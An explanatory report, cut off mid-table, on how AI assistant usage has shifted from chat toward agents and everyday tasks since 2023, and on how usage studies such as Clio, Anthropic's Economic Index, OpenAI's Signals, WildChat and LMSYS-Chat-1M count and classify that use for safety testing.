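# How the use of AI assistants has changed since 2023, and what that does to safety tests

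## How do researchers find out what people use AI assistants for?

AI assistants are programs that respond to requests in ordinary language. Among the best known are ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to write answers, computer code and much else. At first people mostly used these models as chatbots, typing a question and reading the reply. Anthropic (2026) writes in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, that most use was still conversation only a year earlier, and that sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks the model carries out by itself. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew faster than work messages up to July 2025. Both shifts matter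 for safety because developers test their models before release, and every such test rests on some assumption about what people will ask for.

Researchers study how people use AI assistants by analyzing large samples of real conversations or requests. These usage studies report a task mix, which is the share of total use that goes to each kind of task. They include totals and shares, but never the conversations themselves. Most of the large studies come from the companies that run the assistants, because those companies hold the records. The reported mix depends a good deal on whose traffic the researchers can see and how they sort and count it.

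### Three routes to a model

In consumer chat, a person types into an app such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai on an individual account. Other software sends requests to a model through an API (application programming interface). For example, a shop's website might pass each customer complaint to Claude and display the reply without anyone at the shop reading it. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file system, a browser or a command line. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programmers, while Anthropic's Cowork does more general work.

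The company behind a model can see most of what passes along all three routes, but it publishes findings on only part of it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's first large usage study, covered only the free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai. It left out business customers, including everyone on the API, and customers with "zero retention" agreements, whose data Anthropic does not keep. Later Anthropic reports add the "first-party" API, meaning requests that go directly to Anthropic and not through another company's cloud service. Anthropic (2026) describes that traffic as mostly business use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a public set of statistics for July 2024 to September 2026, covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans of ChatGPT but omits enterprise accounts and Codex. OpenAI warns that the figures therefore probably understate business and technical use.

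Agent products are hard to place in this division, because an agent sends its model a stream of requests, much as other software does. In its March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) counts Claude Code in the API sample, where it makes up a large share. The June report gives many results for Claude Code separately and pools Cowork with chat. Anyone comparing two reports has to check what "API" and "chat" cover in each.

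Outsiders see very little of this traffic. Anthropic let three outside research groups study aggregate data in a 2026 pilot, but researchers have otherwise had to rely on public collections. WildChat gathered a million conversations by offering free access to two OpenAI models. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is about the same size, comes from a website where visitors compare models. Neither represents ordinary use well. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contains a great many requests for image-generator prompts, and that LMSYS-Chat-1M contains an unusual number of attempts to probe what a model can or will do.

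### From private conversations to named groups

Even a company that holds the records can't easily have staff read them, because people tell assistants about their health, their employers and their families, and no staff could get through millions of messages a day. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to deal with this, and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Clio uses a model to read the conversations and shows analysts only descriptions of large groups of them.

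Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a WildChat conversation in which a user asks for a social media caption for a short video on why local small businesses should use video marketing.

1. **Extraction.** Clio records several attributes of the conversation, which its designers call facets. Ordinary software can count the turns or messages. For other facets a small, cheap model answers a set question, such as what the user's overall request is, in no more than two sentences and without names or other proper nouns. Here the answer is that the user wants a caption for a video about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses. ("Video" marketing has become "digital" marketing, a small instance of the errors that such methods introduce.)

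2. **Grouping.** A separate program converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the summaries into *k* groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest of *k* centers, moves every center to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. *k* can run to many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret, since they would tell abusers how much coordinated activity could escape notice.

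3. **Naming.** A stronger model receives 50 summaries from inside a group and the 50 nearest ones outside it, and writes a title and description that set the group apart. The caption request lands in "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

4. **Building a hierarchy.** The model proposes broader groups and assigns the narrower ones to them. The captions group goes into one for social media content of all kinds, and that in turn into one for digital marketing.

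5. **Suppression.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

To test how well the process protects privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had an automated auditor rate material from 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. The figure fell to about 1.5% in the summaries, and the auditor found no such details in the group descriptions that analysts see.

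Accuracy is harder to establish, because nobody knows the true mix of topics in real traffic. The team therefore had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics and ran Clio on them. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, but reviewers also checked a random sample of real Claude.ai conversations by hand and judged 93% of the summaries accurate. The usual error was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics. The team estimated that the whole process costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, which helps explain why Anthropic could move from occasional seven-day samples to the continuous sampling of its June 2026 report.

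The suppression step limits what safety researchers can learn from the published studies. A pattern appears only if it recurs across many accounts, so a single case of extreme misuse will not show up, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the size thresholds and the final audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts, but the published studies do not include this view of the data.

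OpenAI pursues the same aim with a simpler system. According to OpenAI (2026), its Signals program uses automated systems to remove identifying details from messages and then classify them, so that no person reads them. The program excludes users who give their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of having their data used for training. To prevent anyone from identifying an individual from the totals, it publishes nothing about small groups and adds calibrated random noise to its statistics, a technique known as differential privacy. OpenAI's guide to the data says that each month's figures are based on a global sample of 100,000 messages, so a breakdown by topic within a single American state uses far fewer.

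### Fixed categories

Clio derives its groups from the data, which helps researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for. It is less useful for comparing one year with another, because a new run can produce different groups. Comparisons require fixed categories. In its *Economic primitives* report, Anthropic (2026) gets these by having Claude answer the same questions about every anonymized transcript, including whether the user's purpose is work, educational or personal.

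To classify the work people do with AI assistants, most studies use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations that predates chatbots. It holds nearly 20,000 task statements, each belonging to an occupation, along with broader "work activities" that many occupations share. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched each of a million Claude.ai conversations to its closest O*NET task. Since no model can weigh 20,000 options well at once, they arranged the tasks in a tree and had Claude choose a branch at each level. They then totaled the results by occupation and by broad field, ignoring any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

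An O*NET label describes a task and is not certain evidence about the person. Someone who wants to eat better may have a conversation that is labelled as a dietitian's work. Studies also apply the list differently. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, uses the broader "intermediate work activities" and labels the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If a user asks how to fix a printer, the user's goal is a repair, while the AI's action is closer to teaching. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*, OpenAI's study of work messages in the United States assigned one "detailed work activity" to each message and gave the classifier up to nine earlier messages for context.

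OpenAI's other scheme sorts messages by what the user wants. A message counts as *asking* if the user seeks information or advice ("Which of these phone contracts is cheaper over two years?"), and as *doing* if the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task ("Write a letter canceling my contract"). It counts as *expressing* if the user conveys a view or feeling without seeking an answer or a task ("I'm so glad to be rid of that company").

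Anthropic instead looks at how the person and the model divide the labor. Handa and colleagues sort conversations into five interaction types and class each type as automation or augmentation. Automation means the person hands over a task with little further input, while augmentation means the person works on the task with the model or learns from the model.

| Interaction type | What happens | Example prompt | Group |
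|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user delegates the whole task | "Format this technical documentation in Markdown" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user relays results, such as error messages, until the task is done | "Now I'm getting a different error" | Automation |
| Task iteration | User and model refine a piece of work together | "Good start, but can we add some concrete metrics?" | Augmentation |
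| Learning | The user wants to understand something | "Can you explain how neural networks work?" | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user has done the work and wants it checked | "Is the logic of my database query correct?" | Augmentation |

The feedback loop is classed as automation, even though it can involve a lot of typing, because the user does little beyond carrying messages between the model and the computer. Handa and colleagues found that nearly all such conversations were about coding and debugging. The line between the feedback loop and task iteration is not sharp, however. Anthropic's June 2026 report illustrates the feedback loop with a user who has an email edited and then asks for a more casual tone, which many readers would call iteration.

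OpenAI's "doing" category is easy to confuse with Anthropic's "automation" category, but they measure different things. Suppose a user asks for a marketing plan and then spends half an hour improving it with the model. OpenAI would count the opening message as doing, while Anthropic would probably class the whole conversation as task iteration, which counts as augmentation.

### What to count

That example also involves a difference in units, because OpenAI labels messages and Anthropic labels conversations. Usage studies count in five main units:

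- A **user** is in practice an account.
- A **conversation** is one thread from its first message to its last; with agents the usual word is session.
- A **message** is one piece of text that the user sends.
- An **API request** is one call from a piece of software to the model, which returns one reply.
- A **token** is the small unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Anthropic's June report counts all the text a model processes and generates, including its internal reasoning.

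A hypothetical day shows how much it matters what researchers count. Suppose 100 people use an assistant. Eighty want personal advice, and each has one conversation of three messages. Fifteen want help with writing, and each has four conversations of five messages. The other five are programmers, and each gives a coding agent twelve tasks, with one message per task. The agent makes 40 requests to complete each task, while each chat message leads to one request. Assume a request uses 500 tokens for advice, 1,000 for writing and 5,000 for coding, because the model has to read files when it codes.

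| Unit of count | Personal advice | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 80 (80%) | 15 (15%) | 5 (5%) |
| Conversations | 80 (40%) | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Messages | 240 (40%) | 300 (50%) | 60 (10%) |
| Requests | 240 (8%) | 300 (10%) | 2,400 (82%) |
| Tokens | 120,000 (1%) | 300,000 (2%) | 12,000,000 (97%) |

Coding is a small share of use in the table's first row and nearly all of it in the last, and both descriptions are correct. Its share drops between conversations and messages, though, because people write so little to an agent. The real figures can be just as lopsided. In Anthropic's June report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt.

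Even a study that reports conversations can over-represent one kind. Tamkin and colleagues picked conversations at random for some samples. For others, they picked the model's replies at random and then kept one per conversation, which favors long conversations because they contain more replies. In the invented day, excluding the coding agent, the second method would raise writing's share of chat conversations from 43% to as much as 56% and lower the share of advice.

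A pre-release safety test is a set of prompts or scenarios that a developer runs on a new model before the public can use it, to see whether and how often it behaves badly. Tamkin and colleagues write that such assessments "can only test for issues we think to look for", and developers can find others by studying records of actual use. Test designers also need to know roughly how common each situation is, because if a model fails often at some tasks and rarely at others, its overall failure rate depends on the mix.

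## What were people asking chatbots in 2023 and 2024?

Outsiders got their first large view of chatbot use from two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers the spring and summer of 2023, and WildChat covers April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers later used both to build safety tests, and used WildChat to forecast how new models would fail, so it matters who took part and what they wanted. Anthropic published its first large set of figures on Claude use in December 2024, and they look quite different from the public collections.

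### A site for comparing models

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected over five months from a website run by a group of mostly university researchers. Visitors could try 25 models for free without registering. They could talk to one model, choose two and read the answers side by side, or start a "battle" between two models whose names the site hid. The group kept people coming back by publishing rankings of the models. The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses, which identify internet connections and so give a rough count of people.

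Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that the site offered by default. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was used in 7,304 conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 in 2,241. So the collection shows what people typed into a demonstration page more than how they used the leading commercial assistants.

Zheng and colleagues sorted the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups by topic. Five groups dealt with coding and software and three with unsafe material, while most of the rest covered general knowledge, business questions and help with writing. Zheng and colleagues write that most questions were about coding and software, which would require those five groups to be unusually large. Tamkin and colleagues later used Clio to analyze LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and found that coding made up 15–25% of conversations. By either estimate, coding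 was one of the main uses. Two of the 20 groups contained so many copies of the same template that Zheng and colleagues suspected scripts had submitted them in batches.

Zheng and colleagues describe most of their visitors as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. People like that often ask questions to test the model, not because they need the answers. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls the conversations "evaluation sessions" and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts cluster near the start. OpenAI's moderation software, which scans text for sexual, violent or hateful content, flagged at least one user message in 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, but in 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. These counts include duplicates, so a few persistent visitors may explain much of the gap.

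### Free GPT-4 in exchange for the transcript

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected conversations from two chatbots that the researchers put on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models and demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Both were free and required no account, but users had to accept the terms and then confirm in a pop-up window that the researchers might publish the data. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China.

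Zhao and colleagues measured both collections in the same way:

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| IP addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average length of a user's message | 70 tokens | 296 tokens |
| Average length of a reply | 216 tokens | 441 tokens |
| Share of exchanges in English | 78% | 53% |

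Conversations were short in both datasets. In WildChat, about 59% were one question and one answer, and only 3.7% went beyond ten exchanges. The average WildChat message was four times as long as the average message in the other dataset, but lengths varied so widely that a few very long prompts must account for much of the difference.

Writing was the most common use in two counts of chatbot conversations. Zhao and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on the opening messages of 1,000 English conversations and labelled 61.9% as "assisting or creative writing", 13.6% as analysis or the explanation of decisions, 6.7% as coding, 6.3% as factual questions and 6.1% as mathematics. Washington Post reporters examined 458 WildChat queries and found 21% creative writing and role-play, 18% homework help, 17% searches and other inquiries, 15% work or business and 7% coding, as summarized on Willison's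 blog (2024).

The two counts of writing differ by a factor of three, probably because the classifier's broad writing category includes school essays and business letters that the reporters filed elsewhere. The two counts agree on coding, but they don't match Clio's 15–25%. Samples of this size could be off by about two percentage points by chance, so the disagreement must come mostly from method. Zhao and colleagues classified only the first message, whereas Clio uses whole conversations.

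### Why a free hobbyist site attracts play

People who use a chatbot for work every day have good reason to open an account, which keeps their past conversations in one place. They also can't safely paste a client's contract or an employer's code into a page with a warning that conversations may be published. A free site with no login therefore tends to lose serious work and keep users who are curious, can't or won't pay, or would rather not attach their name to their questions.

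Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity drew requests that people would avoid making on a site that required registration. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in WildChat, likewise warns that the offer may have encouraged sensitive or forbidden uses. The flagging rates fit this explanation. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and nearly nine in ten of the flagged WildChat messages were sexual. The rate was only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to make public. People presumably leave out embarrassing conversations when they choose what to share, so ShareGPT underrepresents them.

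Free access also lets a few enthusiasts contribute many conversations. One prompt, which tells the model to become an unrestricted author of erotic stories called "Narotica", appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from 211 users. The image-generator requests that Tamkin and colleagues noticed in WildChat were for a program called Midjourney. They made up most of one of the collection's largest categories, which Clio had labeled digital content and marketing. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both collections, also highlights the Midjourney requests and finds WildChat generally more creative in style than LMSYS-Chat-1M.

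Zhao and colleagues warned that hosting the chatbots on Hugging Face, which has a technical audience, might bring in too many programmers and too many coding questions. By their own count, coding made up less than 7%, so either few programmers used the chatbots or those who did mostly used them for other things.

WildChat's researchers kept collecting data after May 2024 and published a larger release that runs to July 2025, but the later data are harder to use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, found huge spikes in the daily number of conversations and IP addresses late in that release. This traffic did not look like conversation, so the study excluded everything from September 2024 onward to avoid most of it.

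### Claude in late 2024

Tamkin and colleagues' main sample begins weeks after that cutoff. It contains a million conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans, held between October 17 and 24, 2024. Clio's largest category was web and mobile application development, which made up more than 10% of conversations and covered only one kind of programming. Teaching and learning made up more than 7%, and business strategy and operations, which includes drafting professional messages and analyzing data, made up nearly 6%. The thousands of smaller groups included dream interpretation, crossword hints, and Dungeons & Dragons games with Claude as game master.

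Two months later, Anthropic sampled another million conversations from the two plans, dated December 16 to 23, for its first Economic Index report, and announced the results in February (Anthropic, 2025). Computer and mathematical tasks had the largest share, at 37.2%, although only 3.4% of American workers hold jobs in that field. Next were arts and media (10.3%), education and libraries (9.3%), office support (7.9%), life, physical and social sciences (6.4%), and business and finance (5.9%).

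The October figure of "more than 10%" covers one kind of programming, while the December figure of 37.2% covers a whole field of occupations, so the jump does not mean that coding tripled in two months. In the December study, Handa and colleagues also used a small model to filter out conversations that could not involve a task from someone's job before assigning tasks to the rest. If that filter had removed a fifth of all conversations, 37.2% of the remainder would be about 30% of the original total.

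Even within the December data, computing's share depends on how the researchers define the category. Information technology accounted for nearly 50% of conversations at the top level of their task hierarchy. The occupational figure is lower, probably because Handa and colleagues divided each task's conversations equally among all the occupations that share it, some of them outside computing. Counting accounts instead of conversations made very little difference, so coding's lead does not come from a few programmers starting many chats.

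Among Claude models, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 attracted relatively more coding, while the older Claude 3 Opus attracted more creative writing and educational work. Anthropic expected coding to be overrepresented because it advertised Claude as a leading model for programmers, and it did not present the sample as typical of AI use in general. By contrast, United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of the study by Chatterji and colleagues, puts programming at only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages.

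The first Index also recorded how people divided the work with Claude. Augmentation accounted for 57.4% of conversations and automation for 42.6%.

| Interaction type | Group | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Task iteration | Augmentation | 31.3% |
| Directive | Automation | 27.8% |
| Learning | Augmentation | 23.3% |
| Feedback loop | Automation | 14.8% |
| Validation | Augmentation | 2.8% |

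Human reviewers checked 150 of these labels and agreed with 90.7%, so the true split could differ by several points. Handa and colleagues think augmentation may be higher than it looks, because the records end when the user leaves the chat. If someone asks for a complete memo and then rewrites it in a word processor, the conversation counts as automation.

### Coding came before agents

Coding was already prominent on the LMSYS site in 2023. Zheng and colleagues also cite an analysis of ChatGPT sessions from that year by the market researcher Rand Fishkin, which put programming help at 30% of use. By late 2024 coding was the leading use of Claude. Among the early samples, coding's share varied more with the service and the method of counting than with the date, so these figures do not show a simple shift from chat in 2023 to code by 2025.

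The mix of tasks on Claude.ai did not change drastically in the following months either. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, computing's share stayed high through August 2025, while education rose from about 9% at the start of the year to more than 12%. In its second Index release, Anthropic found that the balance between automation and augmentation had changed little in two months. In January 2026, it reported that augmentation still made up just over half of Claude.ai conversations, but it found that automation dominated API traffic.

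The larger change was in how people got the work done and which product they used. None of the early samples includes a coding agent such as Claude Code. A programmer using Claude in December 2024 typically copied code out of the chat window, ran it, and pasted the error message back in. The first Index counted such exchanges as feedback loops. A coding agent can run the program, read the error and try again by itself, so the same fix may need only one message from the programmer.

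## How has use of consumer chatbots changed since 2024?

Consumer chat is easier to follow from 2024 on, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each published figures for its own chat app at several dates. Both sets of figures show the same general shift, with people bringing more everyday matters to the apps and technical work making up a smaller share of requests.

### Sorting a million ChatGPT conversations

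The main evidence on ChatGPT use up to mid-2025 is a study by Chatterji and colleagues, who are OpenAI researchers and a Harvard economist. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports 1.5 million, which may be a count of messages.

The sample has the same main limits as the Signals data, and Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT* adds that it covers only logged-in users. It excludes people who opt out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, which people who handle confidential material have good reason to do. Work messages can also drop out of the sample even if people use ChatGPT for work as much as before, for example when an employer buys a business plan for staff who had been using their own accounts.

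GPT-5, one of OpenAI's own models, sorted the messages by answering a fixed set of questions about each one, with the messages just before it as context. OpenAI gives the exact prompts in its guide to the Signals data, which reuses them. One question is whether the message seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment", with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of something else. Other questions cover the topic and the user's intent, which can be asking, doing or expressing.

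OpenAI classifies use as work or non-work, with no separate category for school. A student's essay presumably counts as non-work, along with recipes and holiday plans, because it isn't done for a job. Anthropic puts coursework in a separate category, so its figures for personal use are not equivalent to OpenAI's figures for non-work.

A later study by other researchers, *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), gives some idea of how reliable such labels are. It checked its own classifiers using kappa, a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The classifier that sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use scored 0.82 against 194 hand-labelled conversations. The intent classifier scored only 0.55, and when it chose "expressing" it was right about a third of the time. OpenAI's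 error rates may well differ, but the split between work and non-work is probably more reliable than the split by intent.

### A year of growth outside work

The non-work share of ChatGPT messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later, according to Chatterji and colleagues. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, reports that work messages more than tripled over the year, while non-work messages grew about eightfold.

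New users explain only part of the growth in non-work use. When the researchers grouped accounts by sign-up date, the later groups sent a somewhat larger share of non-work messages. But more than two-thirds of the growth took place within the groups, as people who already had accounts used ChatGPT more and more for things outside their jobs.

The researchers sorted messages into 24 narrow topics and combined those into broad ones, three of which account for nearly 80% of use. The first three rows below give the shares that Search Engine Journal reports.

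| Topic | What it covers | Share of messages, mid-2024 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, health and fitness | Steady at about 29% |
| Seeking information | Facts, products to buy, recipes | Rose from 14% to 24% |
| Writing | Editing, translation, summaries, personal letters, fiction | Fell from 36% to 24% |
| Technical help | Programming, data analysis, mathematics | Fell from about 12% to 5% |
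| Multimedia | Creating or analyzing images and other media | Rose after ChatGPT gained better image tools |
| Self-expression | Chitchat, relationships, games and role-play | Small |

The figures above imply that total ChatGPT messages grew almost sixfold over the year, so requests for writing nearly quadrupled even though their share fell by a third. Requests for technical help more than doubled, but their share fell because other kinds of use grew much faster.

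Programming was the largest part of technical help, at 4.2% of all messages. Technical help's share of all messages fell partly because private use grew. But technical help also fell as a share of work messages, from 18% in July 2024 to just over 10% in July 2025. Writing was the most common work request, at about 40%, and most of those requests were to edit, translate or criticize text the user already had.

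Non-work use includes much more than confiding in a chatbot. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of all messages, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. Some sensitive messages fall under other headings. A question about a medical symptom, for example, would probably count as practical guidance. Still, the mix of uses is very different in public collections such as WildChat. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compared Australian conversations in WildChat with OpenAI's worldwide Signals data. Self-expression accounted for 41% of non-work conversations in the WildChat sample and 11% in Signals. A researcher who relied on WildChat would greatly overestimate how much non-work use of ChatGPT is role-play and chitchat, and underestimate how much is practical advice.

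Messages also shifted from doing towards asking. Over the whole sample, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing, according to OpenAI. Asking and doing were about equally common in mid-2024, but by July 2025 asking had reached 52% of messages and doing had declined. This fits the change in topics, because a request for a piece of writing usually counts as doing and a request for a fact nearly always counts as asking.

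### ChatGPT in 2026

OpenAI has continued the series through Signals. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and non-work use in the first quarter continued "in line with past trends". That could mean the non-work share was still rising or had leveled off, but it rules out a shift back toward work. Among work messages, creating written and visual material was still the most common activity, though its share had dropped. Health-related documentation and information retrieval were among the fastest-growing tasks. OpenAI adds that Codex is probably moving technical work toward coding agents.

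Requests involving images and other media have grown fastest. They rose to 7.8% of messages worldwide after OpenAI released a new image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, according to the company's *From asking to doing* (2026). In Brazil and Colombia, the share was above 10%. These requests include pictures that users upload for analysis and pictures they ask ChatGPT to make, so a safety test with only written prompts now leaves out a noticeable part of consumer use.

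Between 2024 and 2025, the overall trend was toward asking questions and away from handing over tasks, although the title of that report suggests the opposite. The main figure behind the title compares use at work with use outside work. Users are more than twice as likely to give ChatGPT a task at work as they are outside work, where asking questions is still the largest category. That gap could exist without any change over time.

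ChatGPT's users have changed as well. In January 2024, 37% of the users whose first names suggested a gender had typically feminine names, and by July 2025 the figure was 52%. Users under 35 still sent most of the messages in early 2026, but the share from older users has been growing. In France and Czechia, the share from people aged 35 and over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

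Growth has also spread beyond the early markets. In the first quarter of 2026, the Dominican Republic and Haiti each rose nine places in OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person, and Japan rose eight. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The early public collections of chatbot conversations were mostly in English.

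Individual users seem to try a wider range of tasks over time. OpenAI followed a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. After six months, users sent 50% more messages a day than in their first weeks and had tried twice as many distinct tasks, out of 53 that a classifier could recognize. The doubling is weaker evidence of broader use than it sounds, because OpenAI counted every task a user had ever tried, and that total can only go up. Someone who tried image generation once and never used it again would still count as a broader user. The six-month results can also only include accounts opened before December, because the data end in May 2026.

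### Claude.ai becomes less specialized

Claude.ai started from a much more technical base. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found that science and education were both gaining and that Claude's consumer base had broadened over the same eight months. The next two reports cover one week in November 2025 and one in February 2026, and they sort conversations by purpose into the same categories. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's March 2026 report, but the work shares come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, which describes one of that report's charts.

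| Claude.ai | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 46% | 45% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Share of the ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Average US hourly wage for the tasks | $49.30 | $47.90 |
| Years of schooling needed to follow the user's prompts | 12.2 | 11.9 |

Personal use rose by seven percentage points and coursework fell by seven, while work barely changed. If Anthropic had divided use only into work and non-work, as OpenAI did, and counted coursework as non-work, it would have found almost no change. The rise in personal use is therefore not evidence that people were doing less of their work on Claude.ai.

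Part of the drop in coursework occurred because students in many countries were on winter break in early February. Anthropic found that coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break, but it also fell by 5 points where classes were in session. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which overlapped with the sample week, also had an effect by bringing in many first-time users, whom the company describes as more casual.

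The drop in the wage figure, only $1.40 an hour, reflects the same change. Anthropic calculates the figure from what American workers earn for each kind of task, so it doesn't measure the income of the person asking. Questions about sports results and the weather lower the average, as does the decline in coding.

Nearly all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample, so the traffic became less concentrated mainly because those tasks' shares of it changed. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, which covers chat and Cowork together, 25% of personal conversations produce an explanation and 22% a recommendation, while only 6% produce a document. Work conversations most often produce documents and reports, at 20%.

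Newer Claude users devote a larger share of their conversations to personal matters. In February 2026, the share was 44% for the newest users and 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. The tasks most typical of long-standing users included AI research and raising money for startups, while newcomers were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores and ideas for party food.

This is compatible with the finding that established ChatGPT users drifted toward non-work use, because Anthropic compared different people in a single week, while the ChatGPT study followed groups over time. On both services, people who joined later use the product less for work. One week of data can't show whether individual Claude users also shift toward personal use over time, especially since it leaves out people who signed up and then left.

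The automation share on Claude.ai, 42.6% in the first Index, has since risen and fallen. By the September 2025 report, people were more often giving Claude a whole task in one instruction. Automation was below half in the January 2026 report, and in February augmentation rose slightly as more people used Claude to learn things or check their work. Experience does not seem to make people delegate more in chat. The Decoder reports that users with at least six months on Claude were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer ones to simply hand over a task.

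These labels capture only part of delegation. In the three months when augmentation rose, users also left slightly more decisions to Claude, according to Anthropic's separate measure of autonomy. A person can discuss a travel plan over several messages, which counts as augmentation, and still let the model choose most of the itinerary.

### Where the technical work went

Coding remained the largest use of Claude.ai in February 2026, when computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations. The share was 37.2% in December 2024, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Anthropic switched to a newer list of occupations in between. Anthropic also found that, from August 2025 to February 2026, the share of these tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in API traffic, which includes Claude Code.

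Anthropic has data on both products, so it has fairly good grounds for saying that coding moved from one to the other. But this evidence, too, consists of shares. Coding's share on Claude.ai could also have fallen because casual users joined while programmers carried on as before, and probably both happened.

The evidence that programmers left is weaker for ChatGPT. Technical help's share of messages fell by about half in the year to mid-2025, but the number of such messages still grew, and Chatterji and colleagues could not see whether users were also writing code in another product. OpenAI's remark about Codex in 2026 is a plausible explanation, though OpenAI presents it only as likely. The ChatGPT data do show that everyday use grew faster than technical use, which would have reduced the technical share even if no programmers had left.

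### Weekdays, weekends and tax day

The mix of tasks also changes within a week and within a day. Anthropic's earlier seven-day samples were too short to show these patterns reliably. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled continuously and found that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. This difference of nearly 15 points is about twice the rise in personal use between November and February.

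At weekends, people use chatbots less for business correspondence and slide decks. They ask more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice, and this difference is largest in high-income countries. Conversations about starting a business peak on Saturday and Sunday, while those about job applications become less common. A developer who drew test prompts only from a weekday would therefore get relatively few conversations with users who are distressed or worried about their health.

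Requests vary by time of day. Requests for news peak at 7 a.m. local time, and those for business correspondence peak at 10 or 11 a.m. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and questions about how to sleep are most common around 5 a.m.

A full week always contains one weekend, so weekly patterns can't explain the differences between Anthropic's earlier samples. Events that come once or twice a year are harder to average out. School holidays affected the February figures, and the American tax deadline of April 15 had a much sharper effect on a narrower topic. On April 14, 2026, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed at about that level on April 15 and dropped sharply on April 16, so a sample taken a week later would have missed the surge.

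## How does use through the API differ from use in consumer chat?

Chat traffic follows mealtimes and tax deadlines because a person types every message. An API request usually comes from a program that a developer wrote days or months earlier, which runs when an event triggers it, such as an incoming email or a change in a share price. People still start some API requests themselves. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that personal use rises at weekends in the API as it does in chat, though from a lower level.

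### One complaint, handled two ways

Suppose a customer emails a shop to say her new lamp arrived with a cracked shade. An employee using a chat app might type, "Customer got a lamp with a cracked shade and she's pretty annoyed. Help me write back? We can send a new one but no refunds." The employee reads the draft, asks for a warmer opening and pastes the result into an email.

If the shop has connected its mailbox to a model through an API, the same email might set off this request:

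| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
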